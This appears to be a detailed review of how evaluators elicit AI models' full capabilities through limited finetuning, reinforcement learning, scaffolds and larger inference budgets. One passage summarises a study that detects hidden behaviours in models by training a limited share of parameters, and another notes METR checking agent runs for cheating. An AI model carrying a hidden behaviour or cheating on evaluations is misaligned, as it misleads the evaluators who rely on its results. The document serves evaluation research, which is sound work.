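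They also preview results from a companion paper on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with up to 14 billion parameters. The most convincing result comes from an experiment that controlled whether the model already had the skill. When the researchers taught a model multiplication beforehand, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like uncovering, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which measures EDL on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension and science questions, reports that a few bits from a single example are often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

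### Training only a few parameters

Evaluators can also limit what training can teach by limiting how many of the model's parameters may change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper, Donoway and others trained only a few randomly chosen parameters and compared the result with full fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap between the original model and the fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a model scored 20% before training and 80% after full fine-tuning, recovering half of the gap would mean a score of 50%, and recovering 95% would mean a score of 77%. The pattern held across model families and sizes, including reasoning models, across task formats and subjects, and when the models had more computing time for their answers.

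This is strong evidence of uncovering an ability, because so few parameters can't hold much. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters store at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. Nobody could explain a branch of mathematics in that space, so most of the ability the model then shows must have been in the other weights. But some of the gain may be fairly trivial. A few trained parameters could fix a problem like the small Qwen model's endless repetition without revealing any deep knowledge.

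The researchers found that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. For illustration, a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale that passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000 gives about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. The top of the researchers' curve is the score of the fully fine-tuned model, which they had already measured and defined as 100%, so fitting the curve does not reveal the ceiling. Full fine-tuning may also have taught the model something, in which case the top of the curve is above what the original model could do.

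The number of parameters trained also matters. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) could tell models with a hidden behaviour from models without it by training between 3% and 25% of the parameters in small add-on networks. When they trained too few parameters, neither kind of model learned the behaviour, and when they trained too many, both did.

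A similar approach is to limit the number of training examples. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on only 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 produced substantial reasoning in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the larger model already had the ability and the smaller ones did not. Another is that larger models may learn new things from fewer examples. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two.

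### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Researchers disagree most about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a standard way to turn a base model into a reasoning model. This training reinforces the model's own successful attempts, so the model can't learn directly from a solution it never produces. It might still acquire new abilities gradually, if each round of training enables it to solve slightly harder problems.

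Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at the same problems. They used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters for mathematics, and also tested coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

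Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained model will solve only A.

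With so many attempts, a model might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, after they set aside one unclear case, and the trained model had one for four of six. These numbers are small, but the coding results are consistent with them, and a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

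Yue and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled Qwen model outperformed its base model however many attempts both were given. This makes the main result more credible because it shows that the method can detect teaching when it happens. They left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would eventually make a model surpass its base model.

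The replies dispute how far the finding extends. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites two from 2025. Liu and colleagues argue in *ProRL* that prolonged training expands what a model can solve, while Yuan and colleagues argue that models learn new skills by combining old ones. The second argument makes it harder to distinguish sharply between uncovering an ability and teaching one. A model that can already reverse a word and count its letters may still have to learn to do one after the other, and whether this counts as a new ability depends on how finely one divides up abilities.

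*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains both with one attempt and with 256, on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The method finds problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that a teacher can add ability. But a gain at 256 attempts doesn't prove that the base model lacked the solutions, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

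Other results from 2026 mostly support the original finding. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training can commit the model to a wrong approach and eliminate the rare correct one. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two scores match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, a difference of one problem if the test had 30.

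Zhang and colleagues looked for the token choices that account for the gain from reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way, which raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then built a hybrid that samples each token from the base model unless the two models' top choices differ, in which case it uses the trained model's choice. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, yet the hybrid scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%).

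Part of this gain clearly came from ability the base model already had, since a single word could produce it without teaching the model any competition mathematics. The trained model nearly always began its answers with "Alright", and making the base model begin with that word raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain.

The rest is harder to interpret, because 4% of a long answer still includes many choices. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained model had changed the text about 240 times per answer. Many of these changes were only paraphrases, but the useful ones seem to depend on the problem. When the researchers used a fixed rule to insert "Wait", another word the trained model often uses, the base model's score fell to 4.5%.

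With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 61.6%, the trained model 61.4% and the hybrid 67.5%. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Zhang and colleagues show that the trained model's choices can be useful in ways that its own score with many attempts doesn't reflect. They do not conclude that reinforcement learning created solutions that the base model could never find.

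Reinforcement learning in these experiments seems mainly to have made existing abilities more reliable. Whether it raises the ceiling on what a model can do depends on the effort allowed. Training nearly doubled what Qwen3-4B-Base could do with one attempt per problem, but added nothing when there were 256 attempts and a way to recognise the correct answer. The experiments used fairly small models and mostly mathematics, so they are weak evidence about the largest models or about training in which an agent acts over many steps.

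It may be better to treat the distinction as a matter of degree and measure it in bits. Raising a model's chance of solving a problem from 1% to 90% lowers the loss on a success by about 6.5 bits. Raising it from one in a billion to one half lowers it by about 29 bits. The base model could in principle have solved the problem in both cases, but the second would have required an impractical number of attempts, in the billions, so for practical purposes that training has taught the model to solve the problem.

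### Whose ability a scaffold shows

A new scaffold may contain knowledge of its own, so it could teach a model something without changing the model's weights. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had stronger models write scaffolds for a weaker one, usually GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about what people in a story or a scene believe and want. Each stronger model received 195 questions with their answers, wrote a scaffold, tested it on those questions and revised it. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on the full set.

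They did this 72 times, 57 of them to help GPT-5.4-mini. Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488, where 1 is perfect. All 57 scaffolds improved on this, with a mean score of 0.763. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, scored 0.912, well above the 0.619 that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without a scaffold.

The score of 0.912 does not measure GPT-5.4-mini's own ability, because ordinary code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions in that run without any reasoning by the model. The model played a part in only about 550 of the 3,900 answers. In another run, with a scaffold written by Claude Opus 4.7, code answered nearly all the questions and the score was still 0.879. In BigToM, one of the benchmarks, a question's wording often reveals whether a character saw something change, so a program can find the answer by following a rule. GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100% on it, while GPT-5.4-mini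 alone scored 50%, no better than guessing between the two options.

Qian and colleagues found that scaffolds helped most on benchmarks where the model had been doing badly, which they take as a sign that scaffolds recover abilities the model already has. But a program that answers the questions itself would also help most where the model was weakest. A more telling result is that scores were higher when code answered a larger share of the questions (a correlation of 0.72).

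Some of the help was much closer to uncovering an ability than to teaching one. Every scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini enforced the answer format, and most made the model reason in writing before it answered. These measures remove common obstacles and contain almost no knowledge of the subject. Schema, the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, is in between, because it supplies a method but leaves the model to work out the rules of each game.

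GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself and averaged 0.681 with them. Its gain of 0.193 was half the average gain from GPT-5.5's scaffolds. This gain more plausibly reflects GPT-5.4-mini's own ability, because no stronger model contributed. Code still often did much of the answering, but GPT-5.4-mini had written that code. It also had the 195 questions with answers to learn from, so the result is a lower limit on its ceiling only if the allowed effort includes using them.

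If the allowed effort includes any scaffold that GPT-5.5 can write, the highest achievable score is at least 0.912, but that score reflects the abilities of both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. Sunehag's limit on outside input would rule out the winning scaffold, which ran to 1,288 lines of Python. A simple check is to run the same scaffold with a much weaker model in place of GPT-5.4-mini. If the score hardly changes, most of the ability is in the scaffold's code.

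Qian and colleagues also varied how much Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned while it wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The average scores were 0.711 at low effort, 0.793 at medium, 0.807 at high and 0.856 at extra high, and the programs generally got longer. GPT-5.4-mini's weights were the same throughout, and the series mostly tracks how well Opus 4.7 can write programs that answer the questions. Extending the series would therefore not give a sound estimate of GPT-5.4-mini's ceiling.

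## How large the gap between plain and elicited scores is

Measured elicitation gaps range from about zero to nearly 30 percentage points, though OpenAI's adapter added even more on ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator measures a gap by running the same model on the same tasks with two set-ups that differ in one part, such as the tools or the scaffold. The tasks should be ones that weren't used to tune the set-up, because overfitting would exaggerate the gap.

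### Changing one part at a time

The combined gain from two changes can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate gains. In these invented results, each score is the percentage of tasks that a model solves.

| Change A | Change B | Plain | A only | B only | Both | Separate gains added up | Actual joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Larger token budget | 20 | 30 | 24 | 50 | 14 | 30 |
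| Prompt that states the answer format | Grader that accepts other formats | 20 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 29 | 16 |

The larger token budget helps the model far more when it has a command line, because it can then test its programs, and testing uses many tokens. The prompt and the grader both fix the same problem, so whichever is added second makes almost no difference.

The larger budget adds 4 points or 20, depending on whether the model already has the command line. Many evaluators add changes one after another and keep each of them, so the gain measured for each change depends partly on the order. Testing every combination would avoid this, but five changes would require 32 set-ups. A smaller design needs 12: the plain set-up, the full one, the plain one with each change added alone, and the full one with each change removed alone. If adding a change alone raises the score only a little but removing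 it from the full set-up lowers the score a lot, the change works mainly by making the others more effective.

In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) conclude from controlled experiments that prompt wording, reasoning effort and scaffold affect one another, so a change that saves money in one scaffold may not do so in another.

### METR's ladder of GPT-4 agents

In 2024 METR built a graded series of agents based on GPT-4 and tested them on 195 tasks in 12 families, including small programming jobs, server repairs, difficult science questions and numerical estimates. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop the agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

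The weakest set-up was the base model, GPT-4 with only its initial training, in a simple scaffold with a command line and Python. It solved 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30% in the same scaffold.

METR then improved the scaffold in three stages. It first adopted OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls, then added tools for structured reasoning, editing files, browsing and vision. Finally, it had the agent propose eight actions at every step and take the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a version of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions. The finished agent solved 38% of the tasks.

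OpenAI's further training had added about 25 points, roughly as much as METR's best agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR's own work raised the score by eight points, from 30% to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Each score has a margin of error of six points. If the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, so METR may have made a useful improvement that 195 tasks were too few to confirm.

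METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise an agent's ability dramatically once a developer has fine-tuned the model competently. But the size of both gains is uncertain. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so its 5% score may be too low. METR also left out some task families that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo never succeeded at, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and did not try training it on human demonstrations, so someone with the weights might have gained more than eight points. The scores also don't distinguish abilities that OpenAI's training uncovered from those it added.

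### Counting a gain in training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks and eight points on a mathematics test are not the same amount of progress. To compare them, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model's initial training. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of an enhancement, such as a tool or a prompting method. If a model without the enhancement would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score, then

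compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

For example, suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. A tool that adds 7 points improves the score as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(7/10), or about five, so it is worth about five times the compute. More generally, if multiplying compute by *r* adds *s* points, an enhancement that adds *g* points is worth *r*^(*g*/*s*) times the compute. Davidson and colleagues apply this to a program that picks the best of a model's solutions to a mathematics problem. Training the program on ratings of each step, rather than only on whether the final answer was right, added 8 points. Without this change, a model with about 200 times the training compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller model, so the change was worth 200^(8/20), or about eight times the compute.

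This calculation assumes that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. When the researchers had too few scores to fit a line, they looked for a small enhanced model that outscored a larger plain one, which gives a lower limit on how much extra compute would match the enhancement. Toolformer, a 2023 model that can call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

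Most of the enhancements in the survey were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of the compute used in its original training. These gains are probably closer to best cases than to typical ones. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They relied on the papers that introduced each technique, and researchers presenting a new technique have reason to choose tests on which it does well. When a paper allowed several comparisons on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest estimate.

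A bigger weakness is that a figure from one task can't be applied to another. Toolformer's tools improved results as much as using more than 20 times the compute on arithmetic and more than seven times on general question answering, but they gave no gain on translation, even though one of the tools was a translator. Asking a model to reason step by step was equivalent to about nine times the compute or more on some tests with Google's PaLM models. With another family of models, it was equivalent to between 1.2 and 2 times the compute on seven datasets, and the result on an eighth was meaningless.

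A high figure may also mean that extra compute does little on that benchmark. If tenfold compute added only 2 points, the same 7-point tool would count as equivalent to about 3,200 times (10^3.5) the compute, although it solves no more tasks than before. One of the survey's estimates, for fine-tuning and majority voting on a mathematics benchmark, was 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. For many agent tasks the measure has no meaning, because a bare model can't operate a website however much compute went into training it.

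The problem with the invented table also applies to gains measured in compute. Three enhancements that each match a fivefold increase in compute would together match a 125-fold increase if their effects multiplied. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much smaller than the product, but they had too few data to check. They leave to future research whether the total gain from all possible enhancements has a ceiling.

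### Scaffold comparisons from 2026

More recent studies mostly compare whole scaffolds and report the differences in percentage points. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered predictions, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions for a general assistant, 53 at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2. The questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each question three times in every scaffold.

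The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result. The planner-actor-rater scaffold gives the model three roles, one to break up the task, one to carry out the parts and one to review progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds.

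| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, with technical failures counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models (Haiku is the weakest and Opus the strongest), this held at Level 1 but not at Level 2. One likely reason is that Opus already scored 83% at Level 1 with ReAct, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise its score. At Level 2, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Model strength does not explain the differences between companies either, since GPT-5.5 was also a flagship model and its scores hardly changed between scaffolds.

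The 28-point gap for Opus probably overstates what the scaffold's structure adds. A fault in a web tool from Anthropic ended many runs early, mostly in the two planning scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, which may also exclude some harder questions, and counting them as wrong halves the gap. ReAct also had a different web tool from the planning scaffolds and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools and raised Opus's odds of success over ReAct by similar factors in Starace's regression (3.3 and 3.6), so the tools may account for much of the difference.

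The smallest gaps in the table may be mostly noise, because the difference between the best and worst of three scores can never be negative. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the best score would still be about five points higher than the worst on average.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found smaller differences in scores but very large differences in cost. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source coding scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, with a 15-minute limit per task.

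| Scaffold | Qwen: solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |

For the same model, the pass rates of any two scaffolds differ by 0 to 8 points. The largest gap is four tasks, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. The scaffolds attempted the same tasks, so a hard task lowers both scores, and the interval is about half as wide as it would be if they had attempted different ones. The paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer successes than the pass rates imply for four of the six model-scaffold pairings, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

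The 40-fold difference in tokens is uncertain, because the scaffolds may count tokens differently, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause. Goose's totals work out to roughly 500 to 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that normally has to resend its instructions and history each turn. OpenCode uses about 25,000 per turn. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, which report their tokens in the same format, differ by less than a factor of two.

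*Pairing Matters* (2026) tested smaller coding models and found that the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of 9 to 18 for the same model.

The gap seems to be close to zero for METR's time horizons. Many people suspected that these estimates were too low because METR uses fairly simple scaffolds, while Anthropic and OpenAI have put years of work into their coding products, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026 METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold carries out the best one.

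To judge the difference, METR redrew its tasks at random many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, which is practically a tie. Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, so Triframe may be slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. METR also checked for broken runs and cheating, and corrected cases where the grader had rejected right answers because of stray spaces. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

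METR suggests that the coding products did no better because their designers expect a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also thinks that better prompts, such as ones encouraging the model not to give up early, could moderately improve both products. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that might use Codex better.

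### Why some gaps are large and others close to zero

The size of the gap depends heavily on how much work has already gone into the "plain" set-up. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds it had developed to get good results from agents. Preliminary runs suggested that ReAct suits Opus 4.5 and Triframe suits GPT-5, so each product was compared with the better of METR's two scaffolds for its model. The ARC-AGI-3 adapter, by contrast, replaced a set-up in which the model lost most of its earlier reasoning. A gap near zero between two good scaffolds is weak evidence that either one shows the model's full ability, because both may leave the same obstacles in place.

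A model's earlier training matters for a similar reason. GPT-4's base model had no training as an agent, and further training made an enormous difference. Developers now train their models to use tools and to reason before acting, so the models can do both even in a simple loop. But Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off. The planning scaffolds may have made up for some of the missing reasoning, in which case the gaps would be smaller with reasoning on.

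The gap also depends on the type of task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks from real software projects. The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so they had little room to improve. That only partly explains their small gaps, because GLM-5.3 also solved 43 or 44 of the 51 hardest tasks in every scaffold, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents write the logic of video games, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 26% of the tasks in one scaffold and 44% in another.

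A gap that is small on average can also be large on a particular kind of task. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenHands-SDK solved 69% of the tasks that required writing a program from scratch, and the other two scaffolds solved 38%. Each figure covers only 16 attempts, so some of the difference may be luck.

The token limit can create a gap in scores or hide one. Kimi K3 solved almost the same share of Dan and colleagues' tasks in two of the scaffolds, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in the other. Under a tight limit, it would probably have solved fewer tasks in the second scaffold than in the first. An evaluator who reported only that result might blame the scaffold's design rather than the lack of tokens.

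*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tries to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's across whole leaderboards. It treats an agent's ability as the sum of the effects of the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with 143 submissions, the model accounts for 88% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 8% and the pairing for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the scaffold's share is 14% among the 35 submissions where models and scaffolds overlap enough to separate their effects, but the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%.

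The scaffold can still matter for any one model, even though its share is small. The model's share is large partly because the leaderboards include both weak and strong models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, if a model has an even chance of solving a task with an average scaffold, a scaffold one standard deviation better raises that chance to about 62%. The figures are also not causal estimates, because the teams that submitted results chose their models and scaffolds together.

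Bulut's method can also predict a model's score in a scaffold that people have used only with other models. On average, these predictions were wrong by about four points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and seven on SWE-bench Verified. When either the model or the scaffold was new to the data, the error rose to about 11 points. The method is therefore useful for predicting missing scores for existing scaffolds, but much less useful for estimating what a model could do in a scaffold that nobody has built.

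Even scaffolds with similar scores may succeed at different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, if someone picked the best scaffold for each task after seeing the results. This suggests that a model's ceiling can be well above its score in any single scaffold. But trying several scaffolds gives the model several attempts. If three scaffolds each solved 80% of the tasks independently, at least one would succeed on 99.2% of them, even if no scaffold was better suited to particular tasks. A fair comparison would give the model the same number of attempts in its best single scaffold.

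### What academic papers report

Readers can judge how large the gap might be only if a paper describes its test set-up, and most papers leave out important parts of it. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit first published in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They obtained the full text of 4,766 and used a language model to extract the settings each paper stated. Each percentage below counts only the papers to which that setting applies.

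| Setting | Papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Use of tools | 5.6% |
| All applicable parts of the model's configuration | 1.18% |

The last row represents 36 of 3,052 papers. The share rose from 0.60% of papers published in 2023 to 3.00% in 2026, but is still very low. Some of the other papers may have used good scaffolds and tools without saying so. When a paper doesn't report its set-up, a reader can't tell whether a low score came from a plain set-up or remained low after serious elicitation.

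The audit is limited because it covers full texts for only about a quarter of the papers and relies on a language model to read them. Gringras and Salahshoor's "publication elicitation gap" is also broader than the elicitation gap discussed here. They measure it mainly by how far the tested models lag behind the best available at the time, so their headline figure of 10.45 points on a general index of AI capability is not an estimate of what better elicitation would add. To make set-ups easier to judge, they propose a 13-item checklist on which authors would record details such as the exact model version, reasoning setting, tools and scaffold.

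## What a plateau shows when a model is given more compute

Even a paper that describes its tools and scaffold may omit how much compute the model could use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that of 61 papers, company reports and leaderboards, 42 gave no token limit and 47 no time limit. Evaluators can work around this by raising the budget until the score stops rising, then treating that plateau as the model's ceiling. METR (2026) calls this the score at a practical plateau and points out that it has no definite value if the score never levels off. A score can also level off for reasons that have little to do with ability.

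### Building the curve

To find out how a score depends on the budget, an evaluator gives every run a large number of tokens and records how many the model had used when it first succeeded. Call this count κᵢ for run *i*, and let *N* be the number of runs. The cumulative success curve is then

*S*(*t*) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ *t*) / *N*.

Suppose five runs have a budget of 10 million tokens each. Three first succeed after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, and the other two don't succeed within the budget. The curve of success rate against token budget rises to 20% at 0.4 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 6 million, then stays level. One set of runs therefore gives a score for every budget up to 10 million tokens.

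The curve cannot fall, because a run that has succeeded by one point counts as a success at every later point, even if the model then replaces its correct answer with a wrong one. The curve can therefore stay level while the model's latest answers get worse.

The two failed runs show only that the model did not succeed within 10 million tokens. It might have succeeded after 11 million, or it might never have succeeded. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats such runs as censored, a term from statistics for a waiting time when measurement stopped before the event happened.

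METR adds that one long run is not always a good guide to several shorter ones. In the example, the score at 2 million tokens comes from runs with a budget of 10 million. A model that knew it had only 2 million might explore less and answer sooner. Ideally, METR would tell the model its budget and how its work will be scored, but it is unclear how much difference this makes.

### The June 2026 study

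McFadyen and colleagues at AISI drew these curves for seven benchmarks. They ran five of them on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: three generations of Anthropic's Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the other two, both cybersecurity tests, they used earlier AISI results, which bring the total to 12 models. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a security weakness to find hidden text. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

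All six models in the main experiment used the same simple ReAct scaffold, with token budgets between 5 million and 30 million per run. Whenever its context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part. It could submit up to 999 answers per run, but a separate model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing, to prevent endless loops.

Each model attempted each task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, the model was told after every submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved. HealthBench awards partial credit, so its feedback was a score.

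The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published tests typically use. Where that level is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The last column shows the gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
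| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

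The two largest gains varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it. Feedback made almost no difference to the gain on FrontierMath.

The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench came with only a 37% larger budget, so it doesn't show that more compute hardly helps. If each further 37% increase added the same number of points, a tenfold increase would add about nine. The curves of all six models were still rising at 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

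The two results are consistent because they start from different budgets. TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens, and 7.3 million tokens corresponds to its longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so for most tasks the usual budget is closer to 1 million tokens. An evaluator who starts at 7.3 million already has most of the gain AISI measured.

### When a curve counts as flat

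McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget, or cap, by looking at what the last doubling of the budget added:

slope at the cap = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

Suppose a model has solved 40% of its tasks by 5 million tokens and 43% by 10 million. The slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers count a curve as level when the slope is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This curve has not reached a plateau, so the 43% is only a lower limit on what the model could do with more tokens.

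Steady gains can look like a plateau on a graph with an ordinary token axis. AISI reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points on its cyber tasks. Each doubling takes up twice as much of an ordinary axis as the one before, so the curve seems to level off, though it would be a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

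By the study's rule, every model was still improving at the cap on TerminalBench and on the capture-the-flag tasks. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off, but only after the usual budget of 64,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than the newer ones.

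The rule is less reliable when there are few runs. Each model attempted the 12 FrontierMath tasks five times with feedback and five times without, which gives 60 runs in each condition. A single success during the last doubling would add 1.7 points and raise the slope to about 5.5, so a FrontierMath curve counts as level only if no run first succeeded during that doubling. But zero successes in 60 runs is compatible with a true success rate of almost 5%, which would make the slope about 16. The uncertainty is even larger because runs of the same task tend to have similar results.

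Rare successes are also a problem for evaluators who want to save money by stopping a test early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends sampling once further runs no longer change the estimate. It requires extra data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single success may be what the test is meant to find.

A plateau for one model is also a poor guide to the budget the next one needs. AISI reports that many earlier models levelled off quickly on cyber tasks because they lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly. Models from November 2025 onwards could make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who kept the old budget because the old models had levelled off would have recorded those tasks as failures.

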